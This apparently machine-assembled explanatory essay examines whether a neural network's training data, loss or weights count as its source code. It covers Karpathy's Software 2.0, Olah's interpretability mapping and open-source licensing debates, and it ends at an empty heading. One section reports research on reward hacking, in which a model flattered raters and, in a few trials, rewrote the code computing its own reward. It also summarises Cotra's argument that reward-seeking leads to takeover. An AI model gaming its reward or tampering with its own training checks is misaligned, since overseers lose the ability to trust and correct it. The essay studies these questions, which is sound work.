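# Software 2.0 and whether training data and loss are a neural network's source code

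## How a neural network is trained, and what Software 2.0 claims

"Software 2.0" is a name for neural networks considered as a kind of computer program. Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, introduced it in a 2017 essay with that title. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions. In Software 2.0, the programmer supplies examples of the desired behaviour and a rough outline of the program, and a training procedure fills in the rest. Karpathy compared the examples and outline to source code, training to compiling, and the finished network to the compiled program. A finished network is a very large collection of numbers, and it is hard to tell from them how the network arrives at its outputs. If a network has something like source code, people who want to understand the network could study that too.

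### Training a model with one weight

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called *weights* or parameters. Its *architecture* is the fixed pattern of additions, multiplications and other operations in which the weights appear. Large language models have billions of weights, but a function with one is enough to show how training works.

A simple example is the architecture y = wx, where x is the input, y the output and w the only weight. The training data are two pairs of an input and its correct output, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The correct weight is plainly 2. A training procedure finds it using a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on its data. Here the loss can be the mean squared error, which is the average over the examples of the squared difference between the model's output and the correct one.

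L(w) = ½ [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5 (w − 2)²

Training starts at w = 0, where the model outputs 0 for both inputs, the squared errors are 4 and 16, and the loss is 10. The slope of the loss, its gradient, is 5(w − 2). At w = 0 the slope is −10, so the loss falls as w rises. *Gradient descent* moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by the size of the slope times a number called the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the first step takes w from 0 to 1. The slope there is −5, so the next step takes w to 1.5, then 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, each step halving the remaining distance. The loss drops from 10 to 2.5 to 0.625 over the first two steps. As w approaches 2, the model comes closer to doubling its input, though nobody wrote that rule anywhere.

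Training a network with billions of weights follows the same scheme, using backpropagation to compute the slope of the loss for every weight at once. Going through all the data before every step would be slow, so each step usually uses a small random sample, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The order of the examples then makes a difference. A first step that uses only (1, 2) moves w from 0 to 0.4, while one that uses only (2, 4) moves it to 1.6. In this toy case, w reaches 1.68 after the second step in either order, but with many weights, different orders generally lead to different final weights.

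The starting weights are usually random too. They matter when more than one setting of the weights fits the data. If the architecture were y = abx, with two weights, then a = 1 and b = 2 would fit perfectly, and so would a = 2 and b = 1, and the starting point would decide which pair training reached. Computers generate such random choices with a formula that starts from a single number, the *random seed*, and the same seed gives the same choices. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. In the one-weight example, it could be a file containing 1.5. The *training recipe* is everything that goes into a run: the data and their order, the loss, the architecture, the optimizer settings such as step size, and the seed.

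### Source code, binaries and circuits

Source code is text that people write and read, in a language such as C or Python. It includes names for things and comments that explain what a passage is for. A processor can't run C directly, so a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of elementary instructions in numerical form. For example, a line that multiplies a price by a quantity becomes instructions to fetch two numbers from memory, multiply them and store the result. The words "price" and "quantity" are usually gone. A decompiler translates the binary back into something like source code. It can often produce readable code that behaves as the binary does, but it usually can't restore the original, because compilation discards names, comments and part of the structure.

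Trained weights are much like a compiled binary. *Wasted large language models* (2026), a paper on the environmental cost of AI models, treats them as low-level instructions for multiplying and adding numbers in a specific way, and credits Karpathy with popularizing this view. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers use a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to work out the algorithm it runs, which is a sort of decompiling.

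A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a passage being in French. Features are often represented as directions. The network's intermediate results, called activations, form a long list of numbers, or vector, and the further this vector extends in a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

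The *induction circuit* is a standard example. It occurs in transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared in the first paragraph and "Ada" has just appeared again, the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace". In its simplest form, it needs two stages. The first records at each position the token just before it. The second finds a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

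### The 2017 essay

Karpathy's starting point was that nobody writes a network's weights by hand, because there are too many. Instead, he wrote, programmers state some constraints on the program's behaviour and "search the program space for a program that satisfies the constraints" (quoted in *Data ex machina*, Boykis's 2017 reply). In the one-weight model, the program space is a line, and each value of w is a program (w = 3 is "triple the input"). The two examples are the constraints, and gradient descent is the search.

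Smoothness makes such a search feasible. According to the lecture notes in Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), Software 2.0 restricts the search to a continuous part of program space, where backpropagation and SGD are efficient. A slight change to a weight changes the output slightly, so the search has a slope to follow. In a C program, by contrast, changing one character will most likely prevent compilation, with no indication of which character to try next. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) defines differentiable programming in terms of this smoothness. It describes networks as parameterized programs and gives "software 2.0" as another name for writing programs that gradient-based optimization can tune from end to end.

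Training a neural network is useful because, for many tasks, it is easier to collect examples than to write the program. *Agility in Software 2.0* (2021), which calls Karpathy's label "somewhat cheeky", accepts this for many applications that map an input to an output. The usual example is recognising objects in photographs. People can label a million pictures, but no one has written rules that work as well as a network trained on them.

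Karpathy compared training to compiling in a paragraph that the programmer Simon Willison (2022) reproduced on his blog. He wrote that the source code of Software 2.0 "most often" consists of the dataset, which defines the desirable behaviour, and the architecture, which gives the rough skeleton of the code but leaves the weights to be filled in. Training "compiles the dataset into the binary", which is the final network. Because architectures and training systems were becoming commodities, he expected most of the active development to consist of "curating, growing, massaging and cleaning labeled datasets".

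To debug a network that fails on some rare case, the programmer adds labelled examples of that case and trains it again, whereas an ordinary programmer would edit a line of code. According to the 2019 lecture, labelling at Tesla took many rounds because lane lines look different across the world and even traffic lights can be ambiguous. Karpathy divided the staff into "2.0 programmers", who label data, and "1.0 programmers", who maintain the tools that display the dataset, flag disagreements between labellers and highlight likely mistakes.

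Karpathy acknowledged that the search produces a large network that works well, but that it is very hard to tell how it works. The network can also "silently fail", in his phrase, for example by adopting biases from its training data that nobody notices because there are too many weights to examine.

Boykis thought this admission undermined much of the proposal. She argued that the best way to understand software is to know how it was written and to have the source code so that one can change it, and asked what an engineer should do when a network cannot tell a red light from a green one and no one knows why. Boykis also divided a project into six steps (collecting data, cleaning it, selecting features, designing the network, training, evaluation) and assigned only network design and training to the computer. Karpathy also left the data to people, so the two agree more about the division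 of labour than the reply suggests. The objection about understanding is harder to answer, because adding pictures of red lights may well fix the fault without the engineer learning what it was.

### What the list of source components leaves out

A dataset and an architecture alone do not determine the trained network, as the one-weight model shows. With the same two examples and the same y = wx, raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.4 makes w alternate between 0 and 4 forever. At 0.5, w goes from 0 to 5, then −2.5, then 8.75, moving further from the answer each time. The loss is also missing from the list, unless it counts as part of the dataset or the training system.

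Karpathy later gave a fuller list in *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026), a complete small language model in 200 lines of Python, published in February 2026. He wrote that the algorithm needs a dataset, a tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), an engine for computing gradients, an architecture, an optimizer, a training loop and a loop for running the result. He described everything else as efficiency. The script also sets a random seed near the top. ai-tutorial's *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, an annotated copy of the script, explains that this makes the results reproducible.

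People who need to compare training runs control the seed. *Deep4ge* (2026), a dataset for diagnosing faults in training, gathered 59 training programs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and accepted only those that could be repaired to run deterministically. It then fixed the seeds, the data split and the initial settings so that chance variation would not obscure the differences between faults.

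An ordinary compiler is supposed to preserve what a program does whatever its settings, and programmers don't count those settings as source code. Step size and seed could be seen as compiler settings too, but the step sizes above show that training doesn't guarantee the same behavior when the settings change. How much the omitted parts matter in real networks is an empirical question, and the answer affects which parts of the recipe should count as source code.

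The essay also assumes that a programmer can specify the goal through data or a score, such as winning at Go. The two training examples fit "double the input", but they fit y = x² − x + 2 equally well. For an input of 3, the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 8. Only the choice of y = wx as the model excludes the second rule. A dataset defines behaviour on the inputs it contains. On an *out-of-distribution input*, a kind of input absent from the training data, behaviour depends on the rest of the training recipe, and the programmer may never have considered the case.

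### Later versions of the scheme

In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy added a third kind of program. Large language models can do many different tasks depending on the text they receive, so he described them as a new kind of computer and their prompts as programs in English. His example was classifying text as favourable or unfavourable, which one can do by writing Python code (1.0), training a network on labelled examples (2.0), or giving a language model a prompt that includes a few worked cases (3.0). He also used "Software 2.0" for the weights themselves, and likened adjusting a published image generator to committing a change to a code repository. This fits poorly with his 2017 account, in which the weights were the compiled binary.

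A November 2025 restatement of Software 2.0, which Willison (2025) quotes, shifts the emphasis from examples to objectives. People specify an objective, such as classification accuracy or a reward function, and use gradient descent to search program space for a network that does well on it. Labelled data are now one of several ways to specify the objective. The approach best suits tasks a machine can practise, meaning that it can start afresh, make many attempts, and have each one scored automatically.

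In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) later had an AI agent revise part of the training recipe. A person edits a file of English instructions. The agent reads them, changes the training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. It repeats this about a hundred times a night. The data and the evaluation stay fixed, but the agent may change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and other parts of the training code. Much of what it edits is absent from the 2017 list of source components.

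By April 2026 the list had grown. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, describes Software 2.0 as arranging "datasets, objectives, and neural network architectures". A language model drafted that text from a talk, and Karpathy read it before posting. Others have continued the numbering. *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) uses "4.0" for a combination of people, neural networks and a symbolic part with a verifiable structure, and notes that learned weights never fully replaced written code. Prompts have not replaced weights either, because a prompt's effect depends on the language model that interprets it, and that model is produced by training.

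The difficulty that Karpathy conceded in 2017 remains, and there are two ways to approach it. In the April 2026 text, he suggests that the improvement in chess with OpenAI's GPT-4 may have come from adding much more chess to its training data. If that is right, it explains where the ability came from but not how the weights turn a position into a move. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability would try to recover that algorithm from the weights. Those in *developmental interpretability*, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training, would ask how the games, the loss and the rest of the training recipe produced the algorithm. Some researchers hold that this is the better question to start from. Whether it has a precise answer depends on how much of the algorithm the recipe determines, and on whether anyone can work that out without running the training.

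## What in a neural network corresponds to source code

In ordinary software, source code determines what the program does, can be read by people, is what programmers edit to change the program, and records at least part of what its author intended. One set of text files has all four properties, so nobody has to decide which property makes it the source. In a neural network, these properties belong to different things, and people who agree about how training works still disagree about which part is the source code. Karpathy identified the dataset and the architecture as the source code. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, thinks a trained network has no source code until somebody writes it. Open-source organisations also have to take a position, because their rules require a program to come with its source.

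### Olah's mapping

In the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared neural networks with ordinary software. Engineers producing ordinary software write down goals or a design document, then write source code, then compile it into a binary. With a neural network, they choose a training objective, and optimization turns it directly into parameters. "There was never anything like source code in the middle", he said. Interpretability researchers try to produce the missing source code from the parameters.

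The one-weight model shows where Olah and Karpathy disagree. For Karpathy, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) together with y = wx are the source, and w = 2 is the binary. On Olah's account, the pairs and the squared error are more like a customer's request for something that turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 4. The source code would be a line such as "return 2 * x", which nobody wrote but anyone can write after training by looking at w.

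Olah had set out the correspondence in a June 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*.

| Ordinary programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, or memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction |

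The table has no row for source code, data or loss. It describes a trained network as it runs, so it doesn't settle whether the data count as source code. It does conflict with Karpathy's account of the architecture, which he counted as a rough skeleton of the source code. Olah counts it as the machine that runs the binary. Both descriptions fit, because the architecture limits which programs the search can reach during training and afterwards executes the program that the search found.

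In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Chelsea Voss and colleagues had compared weights to assembly instructions, the elementary instructions of a compiled program. Such instructions mean little to a reader who doesn't know what the stored numbers stand for. Olah gives the example y = x + 5, which is meaningless until one knows what x and y are. A weight describes how one activation affects another, and a researcher can likewise interpret it only after working out what both represent.

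Once those meanings are filled in, some weights read rather like definitions. In the talk, Olah described a car detector in an image-recognition network that draws on a window detector for the upper part of its field and a wheel detector for the lower part. He and his colleagues also understood curve-detecting neurons well enough to rewrite the whole circuit from scratch. This is good evidence that something like source code can exist for part of a network. Many neurons, however, respond to several unrelated features. Olah's explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In one toy model, five features shared a two-dimensional space. Superposition leaves researchers without a ready-made list of variables, and Olah expected much of the field's success to depend on solving this problem.

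*Reading Made-Up Minds*, an undated essay on interpretability, combines the two views. It calls learning "a compiler whose source is data" and also describes the circuits researchers have found as fragments of recovered source. These are different senses of "source". An ordinary program's source code is both the text it was made from and a description of what it does, so a decompiler that recovers such a description also approximates the original text. A neural network is made from a dataset, while a recovered circuit describes what the network does. Decompiling a network therefore produces an algorithm that nobody wrote and does not recover the dataset.

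### The preferred form for making modifications

The GNU General Public License (GPL), a free-software licence, requires anyone who distributes a program to supply its source code. Without a definition of source code, distributors could comply by supplying a deliberately unreadable version. As All Things Open quotes it, the GPL defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Under this definition, what counts as source code depends on what people edit when they want to change the program's behaviour.

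The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, spent two years working out how the test applies to AI. It released version 1.0 of its answer on 28 October 2024, and BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) called the lack of a requirement to open the training data a gap that would eventually need filling. According to the Open Source Initiative, the preferred form for modifying a machine-learning system has three parts, and a developer must release all of them:

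- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, including where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can get the parts that are available
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system, with its settings
- the parameters, which may include checkpoints.

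The Initiative had never required open-source programs to come with an open compiler. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that compilers are standardized, while training code is not. By this reasoning, a setting such as step size belongs with the source rather than the compiler if another person's compiler would otherwise produce a different program.

The Open Source Initiative's argument about data is less convincing. It holds that training data "does not equate to a software source code". People write the Linux kernel, can read it, and can reliably rebuild the binary from it, whereas language models develop behaviour that is often unpredictable, and even their makers struggle to repeat a training run. These are reasons to doubt that the data determine the behaviour, but they are equally reasons to doubt that the training code does, and the definition requires the training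 code. The Initiative also reports that its volunteer working groups thought the training and data-processing code mattered more for modifying a system than access to the data. This is directly relevant to the GPL's test, though the answer presumably depends on which modifications the volunteers had in mind. A third reason is legal. Hospitals, for example, can often train on patient records that they may not share.

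Critics objected before the release. Some defenders had compared missing data to the proprietary system libraries that open-source programs may rely on. The forum post *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* rejects the comparison. It argues that a user can run the text editor Emacs on Apple's proprietary macOS and still verify what Emacs does, but that a model's output depends on its training data in a way that a program's output doesn't depend on a library. *The Missing Third Leg*, another post there, complains that projects that publish their data would have to share the name "open source" with competitors that don't.

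Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, faced the question in practice because its main archive accepts only software that meets its free software guidelines. Pappacoda (2025), in *Why you cannot "apt install" an LLM (yet)*, gives the example of gnubg, a backgammon program that has been in Debian since 2001 and includes neural network weights. For more than twenty years, nobody cared that these weights had no source code. In April 2025, the developer Mo Zhou proposed Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) on AI models, under which a model released without its original training data or training program would fail the guidelines. According to the proposal's own appendix, almost no useful model could then enter the main archive.

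The mailing-list debate produced three positions on what the source is. Russ Allbery (2025), a former maintainer of gnubg, argued that source code should let people audit a program and see how it was constructed, as well as modify it. He wrote that weights are enough for some modifications, but that he could not analyse them to learn what labelling choices the makers had made. He gave the case of a company that trains a model to favour its own products. People with the data can look for the examples responsible and, for a small model at least, rebuild it without them, while people with only the weights have to reverse-engineer the bias.

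Aigars Mahinovs (2025) drafted an alternative that treats the description of the data as the real source and the dataset as an intermediate product of the build. Somebody with the description could gather new data and train an updated model, and Debian would not have to store the old data. Stefano Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist, wrote that the weights and code are enough source for users content with the modifications that are possible without training data, such as *fine-tuning* (training a finished model further on new examples).

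Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, writing that the community was "underprepared to vote on this". Allbery agreed and counted himself among those who had not thought the matter through. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), which its developers voted on that August, sets expectations for people who use AI tools in their Debian work but still leaves open what counts as a model's source. The size of training datasets is part of the obstacle. Pappacoda noted that the original dataset of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, was 40 gigabytes, when Debian's largest package was 1 gigabyte.

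The Open Source Initiative has kept its definition. In September it published *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), which argues that weights alone let people run and fine-tune a model but not fully study or modify it. It cites an experiment in which researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, and watched the model memorize and forget it. They could do this only because Ai2 had released the data and checkpoints. Few developers release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition asks for. In October 2026 the Initiative held an *Open Source AI Salon* in Raleigh, North Carolina, to examine the definition's impact and practical use. Its November announcement described the meeting as the first in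 a series about the definition's future.

### Judging the candidates

The licensing debate is mostly about where people make changes. The other three jobs of source code give different rankings.

| Candidate | Fixes behaviour | People can read it | People make changes there | States what the author intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset and architecture | In part | One example at a time | Yes | Through examples |
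| Whole training recipe | Yes, if the run is exactly repeatable | As above, plus readable code | Yes | Through examples and a score |
| Description of the data | No | Yes | Yes, when building a new dataset | In part |
| Loss alone | No | Yes | Sometimes | As a score |
| Weights, run on the architecture | Yes | Hardly | Yes, by fine-tuning | No |
| Algorithm recovered from the weights | As far as the recovery is correct | Yes | Rarely | No |

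The strongest reason to call the weights source code is that, together with the architecture, they determine the network's output for every possible input, including inputs nobody considered (apart from any random choice made when the model runs). But they are hard for people to read, which is the main reason against calling them source code and the reason interpretability exists as a field.

Developers also modify a model's existing weights when they fine-tune it. If the one-weight model has w = 2 and should give 3 for an input of 1, one step with the squared error (w − 3)² and a step size of 0.1 moves w to 2.2. This calculation doesn't use the old examples, but it depends on the old weight, since the same step from w = 0 would give 0.6. The source of the fine-tuned model therefore includes the weights of the earlier one. Fine-tuning is roughly like patching a binary, which programmers usually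 do only when they lack the source code. Companies routinely fine-tune models even when they have all the data, because training a large model from scratch costs far more.

Training data are easier to read than weights, but there is too much for a person to read in full. Anyone can read a single training document, but language models train on trillions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words. Allbery allows for this by asking that source be transparent to "humans or their tools". Tools would then have to do most of the reading, and somebody has to show that their output is enough to understand the model.

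How clearly training data expresses developers' intentions depends largely on the kind of data. Karpathy was writing in 2017 about labelled examples. When a Tesla employee labelled a traffic light as red, the label was an instruction about what the network should output. The people who wrote the web pages in a language model's training data weren't instructing the model, and its developers don't want it to agree with every page. The developers express their intentions more clearly in how they filter the pages and in the examples they use for fine-tuning. A labelled dataset is therefore much more like source code than a scrape of the web is.

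If only one thing can be called a neural network's source code, the whole training recipe is the best candidate. It includes the things people change, and it records more of their intentions than the weights do. But to the extent that the recipe determines the network's behaviour, it does so through training, which differs from compiling in several ways.

### How training differs from compiling

The definition of a programming language determines what "return 2 * x" returns when x is 3, so a compiler is faulty if the program it produces returns 7. The training pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) are equally consistent with outputs of 6 and 8 for an input of 3, so they don't specify a meaning that training must preserve.

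C does have similar gaps. Its standard leaves some operations undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store, and a compiler may then do anything. Programmers try to avoid these cases, whereas people train networks in order to use them on inputs for which the dataset doesn't define an output, which are almost all inputs. The network's output on these inputs depends partly on the *implicit bias* of the training procedure, which is its tendency to produce certain solutions among the many that fit the data equally well.

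This also makes the Open Source Initiative's phrase "substantially equivalent" hard to apply. Two networks may make the same predictions on every available test but behave differently on other inputs. Whether they count as equivalent depends on which inputs matter, and the definition doesn't specify any.

A trained network may not match its training data, even where the data are explicit. If the examples are (1, 2) and (1, 4), gradient descent on the squared error settles at w = 3, a value that appears in neither example. A compiler given two contradictory definitions of one function would normally stop with an error message. Real datasets contain many contradictions and mistakes, and a network that gets 99% of its training examples right may be excellent, though that accuracy would be unacceptable in a compiler translating lines of code.

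Training data also maps to weights differently from how source code maps to a compiled program. A compiler can record which line each instruction came from, and debuggers use that record to show a programmer the line where a program crashed. In training, a single example may slightly change nearly all the weights, by amounts that depend on every earlier step, so no weight comes from just one example.

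### The loss and what the network pursues

The loss looks like the most direct statement of what the programmer wants. But a network trained to have a low loss isn't necessarily trying to have one, even though a program written to sort lists does sort them. The loss scores the network's behaviour during training, and the training procedure keeps changes to the weights that improve the score. Any algorithm that scores well is therefore acceptable, whatever it represents internally.

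Evan Hubinger and colleagues worked out one version of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and its objective is the loss. The network it produces might be an optimizer too, with its own objective, which they call a *mesa-objective*. Training selects for good performance on the training data, so it can't separate two objectives that lead to the same behaviour on that data. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who want many other things and use contraception.

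*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, shows the gap in a simple case. They trained an agent in a video game where it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally still ran to the right-hand end, because getting the coin and going right had earned the same score during training. A simple habit of moving right would produce this result, so the experiment doesn't establish that the agent was an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it, a system that searches for plans using an internal objective.

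Alex Turner went further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about reinforcement learning, in which a network acts and receives a numerical reward. In one basic method, each update to the weights is

change in weights = α × R × ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the network assigned to the action it took, ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely, R is the reward and α is the step size. The reward is a multiplier in the training procedure, so a reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1. The network need never receive the reward as an input or represent it. Turner concluded that reward shapes the computations inside a network, and that people should not assume those computations will be directed at obtaining reward.

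His conclusion depends partly on how a system works. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, predicts future rewards and searches for moves that lead to high ones, so reward does play a part in its decisions. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that capable systems may come to pursue reward even without a design like MuZero's. Because human raters make mistakes, a model that works out what they will reward, and does that, will outscore one that is simply honest and helpful, so training would favour the first.

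Some evidence supports her concern. For *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on tasks with rewards it could game, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. The model hadn't been trained to change that code, but it did so in a few trials, well under 1% of the total. So a network can come to seek reward, or something close to it. Neither Cotra's argument nor this experiment shows that the loss alone causes this, and two networks trained with the same loss could differ in whether they seek reward. A loss is therefore best understood as a specification, which the trained network may satisfy for reasons that aren't part of the specification.

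### Four claims to test

The analogy still has some use despite these differences, but programmers take certain properties of source code for granted, and whether training has those properties is an empirical question. There are four main properties of this kind.

1. **The same source gives the same program.** To test this, researchers train several networks from one recipe, change only the random seed, and compare the algorithms that result as well as the scores. Repeating a run with the same seed on the same hardware is a much weaker test, because it mainly shows that the computer can repeat its arithmetic.
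2. **Editing the source changes the program predictably.** Researchers add, remove or alter training examples, state in advance what they expect to change, and train again. The rest of the network's behaviour matters too, since an edit that fixes one fault and causes three others is hardly predictable.
3. **Reading the source foretells behaviour.** Somebody who has the data and the rest of the recipe, but has not seen the trained network, forecasts what it will do. The forecast should beat one from a person who knows only what networks of that kind usually do.
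4. **Behaviour can be traced to lines of source.** Given something that a finished network does, researchers name the training examples responsible. If they are right, a network trained without those examples should no longer do it.

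## Explaining how a network works and explaining how it came about

Someone who has the complete training recipe for an image classifier, and can retrain it, edit its data and forecast its scores, may still have no idea how the network tells a cat from a dog. Whether that person understands the network depends on what an explanation should contain, and researchers disagree about that. Some prefer to explain a network by its recipe, because the recipe is short. Others object that a recipe explains only how the network came about. Still others argue that anyone who ignores how it came about will misinterpret what is inside.

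### The argument from compactness

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued that the code that trains a network is far easier to understand than the network it produces. They wrote mainly for neuroscientists, hoping to interest them in learning and development, but their argument starts from artificial networks.

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students in deep learning courses come to understand such code. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone can inspect every weight and activation, yet nobody the two researchers knew felt they understood how such a network classifies an image or chooses a move in Go. Complete access to a system is therefore not enough to understand it.

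Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding also needs a compact description. A few pages of code are short enough to reason about, so someone who understands them can invent variants and use them on other problems, which nobody can do with a list of a million numbers.

Some systems have compact descriptions. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules is unbeatable. No one knows a comparable set of rules for Go. People have written many books of advice on the game, but any short list of rules leaves out others that matter a great deal. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, so a rule that excluded half of them would still leave an enormous number. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity.

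Vision also can't be described briefly, because it depends on many separate facts about the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and these facts don't follow from a simpler one. Researchers who tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed networks. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that the architecture, the loss and the learning rule are the most promising things to understand, and that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work.

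If Go is complicated, a full account of a strong Go network will be long, but parts of the network may still have short, true descriptions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical paper on mechanistic interpretability, holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. By that standard, the induction circuit is a compact explanation of how a language model continues repeated text, though it leaves out nearly everything else the model does. Lillicrap and Kording propose a different test, that a useful description of a trained network would let people construct a powerful network without training it. The curve-detecting circuit that Olah and his colleagues rewrote from scratch passes a version of this test, but only for a small part of one network.

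Someone can accept that weights are incompressible without turning to training for an explanation. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and doubts that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. A summary that short would omit the unusual cases, where the risks often are. But the article recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons in the finished model, and doesn't argue for studying how the model was trained.

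### What the short recipe leaves out

The hundred lines of code need the photographs to produce an object recogniser. Lillicrap and Kording concede that the data can't be communicated in any straightforward sense. A person could hear every image and label described and still not meaningfully understand them as a whole.

Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, called the dataset "undeniably non-compact" and asked whether scientists must include all of ImageNet in their description of how vision works, or might instead find a set of statistics that captures what matters in the images. Most earlier work on image statistics covered simple correlations, which are not enough for recognising objects.

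Lindsay's objection seems right. The recipe looks small only if one leaves out the data, and the weights are large partly because they contain information from that data. A million photographs of 200 by 200 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contain 120 billion numbers, far more than the millions of weights they are supposed to explain.

Lindsay also suspected that trained networks have shorter descriptions than people had found. Some training methods produce networks that work equally well with a fraction of the weights, and in one study researchers could predict as many as 95% of a network's weights from the other 5%. Both results show that the number of weights overstates how much there is to describe, though neither makes the weights readable.

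A compact recipe might not be much help with prediction anyway. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a formula from population biology:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

Ten steps from 0.51 lead to about 0.530, and ten steps from 0.52 lead to about 0.996. The rule is short, but reading it gives little sense of where a particular starting value will lead.

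They distinguish *prediction opacity*, which is not knowing which patterns in the world the finished network relies on, from *learning opacity*, which is not understanding how the weights develop during training. An engineer with the code, settings and data has a complete description of the learning process, so learning opacity can't be due to missing information. But engineers often can't anticipate, even roughly, what a change to the code, settings or data will do before they run the training.

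In experiments from 2010 and 2015 that Stein and Raidl cite, changing only the spread of the random starting weights altered one network's test error by up to 12% and determined whether another network learned at all. In a third experiment, researchers altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the network's predictions changed for 16 of 30 test images. They designed the alteration to do damage, so an ordinary image probably has much less influence. But the experiment shows that a person could examine the training data carefully and still miss what mattered.

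Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, because sensitivity to the starting weights and the data is part of how networks learn. This is a stronger claim than the usual one, that opacity depends on who is trying to understand the process. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), defines a process as epistemically opaque relative to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about the process. On his definition, training could be opaque to people but clear to a more capable agent.

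However, some of the guesswork has already been removed by a method that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which tunes the step size on a narrow network and reuses it on a much wider one. They expect a "mechanics" of learning that predicts coarse quantities, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They acknowledge that this theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself and would need mechanistic interpretability alongside it. The theory might predict a network's error rate long before it could predict how the network represents a cat.

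Knowing how a network was trained also gives a reason to trust it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) classes this reason, like a good track record, as external to the content of the prediction. A radiologist might trust a network because it learned from a million well-labelled scans. But if a new scan were unlike any of those, the radiologist would want to know what the network had responded to in the picture.

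### Weights as a finite description

In the 2022 essay that the table matching programs to networks comes from, Olah answers the worry about size. He begins by noting that a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30, so nobody could understand a network by checking its output for each one. He thinks considering only realistic images doesn't help enough, because an arbitrary object could enter almost any photograph from any side.

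Programmers who reverse-engineer software face the same explosion of possible inputs, and they get around it by reading the code, which is a finite description that covers every input. A network's weights are also a finite description. A network that adds up those 100 pixels, each multiplied by its own weight, has 10^30 possible inputs but only 100 numbers to understand. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, but operating systems are also very large, and people often understand them eventually.

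Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and he does not promise a short explanation. This is a good reply to Lillicrap and Kording, because no one keeps a whole operating system in mind, yet it would be odd to say its developers don't understand it. They understand the part they are working on and know how to find out about the rest.

The comparison is also weaker because people divided the operating system into parts with separate purposes, and nobody did this for the network. Olah's argument therefore depends on overcoming superposition. If researchers can't separate the activations into variables with clear meanings, the weights, though finite, might be no easier to understand than the list of inputs and outputs.

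### Saphra's case for studying history

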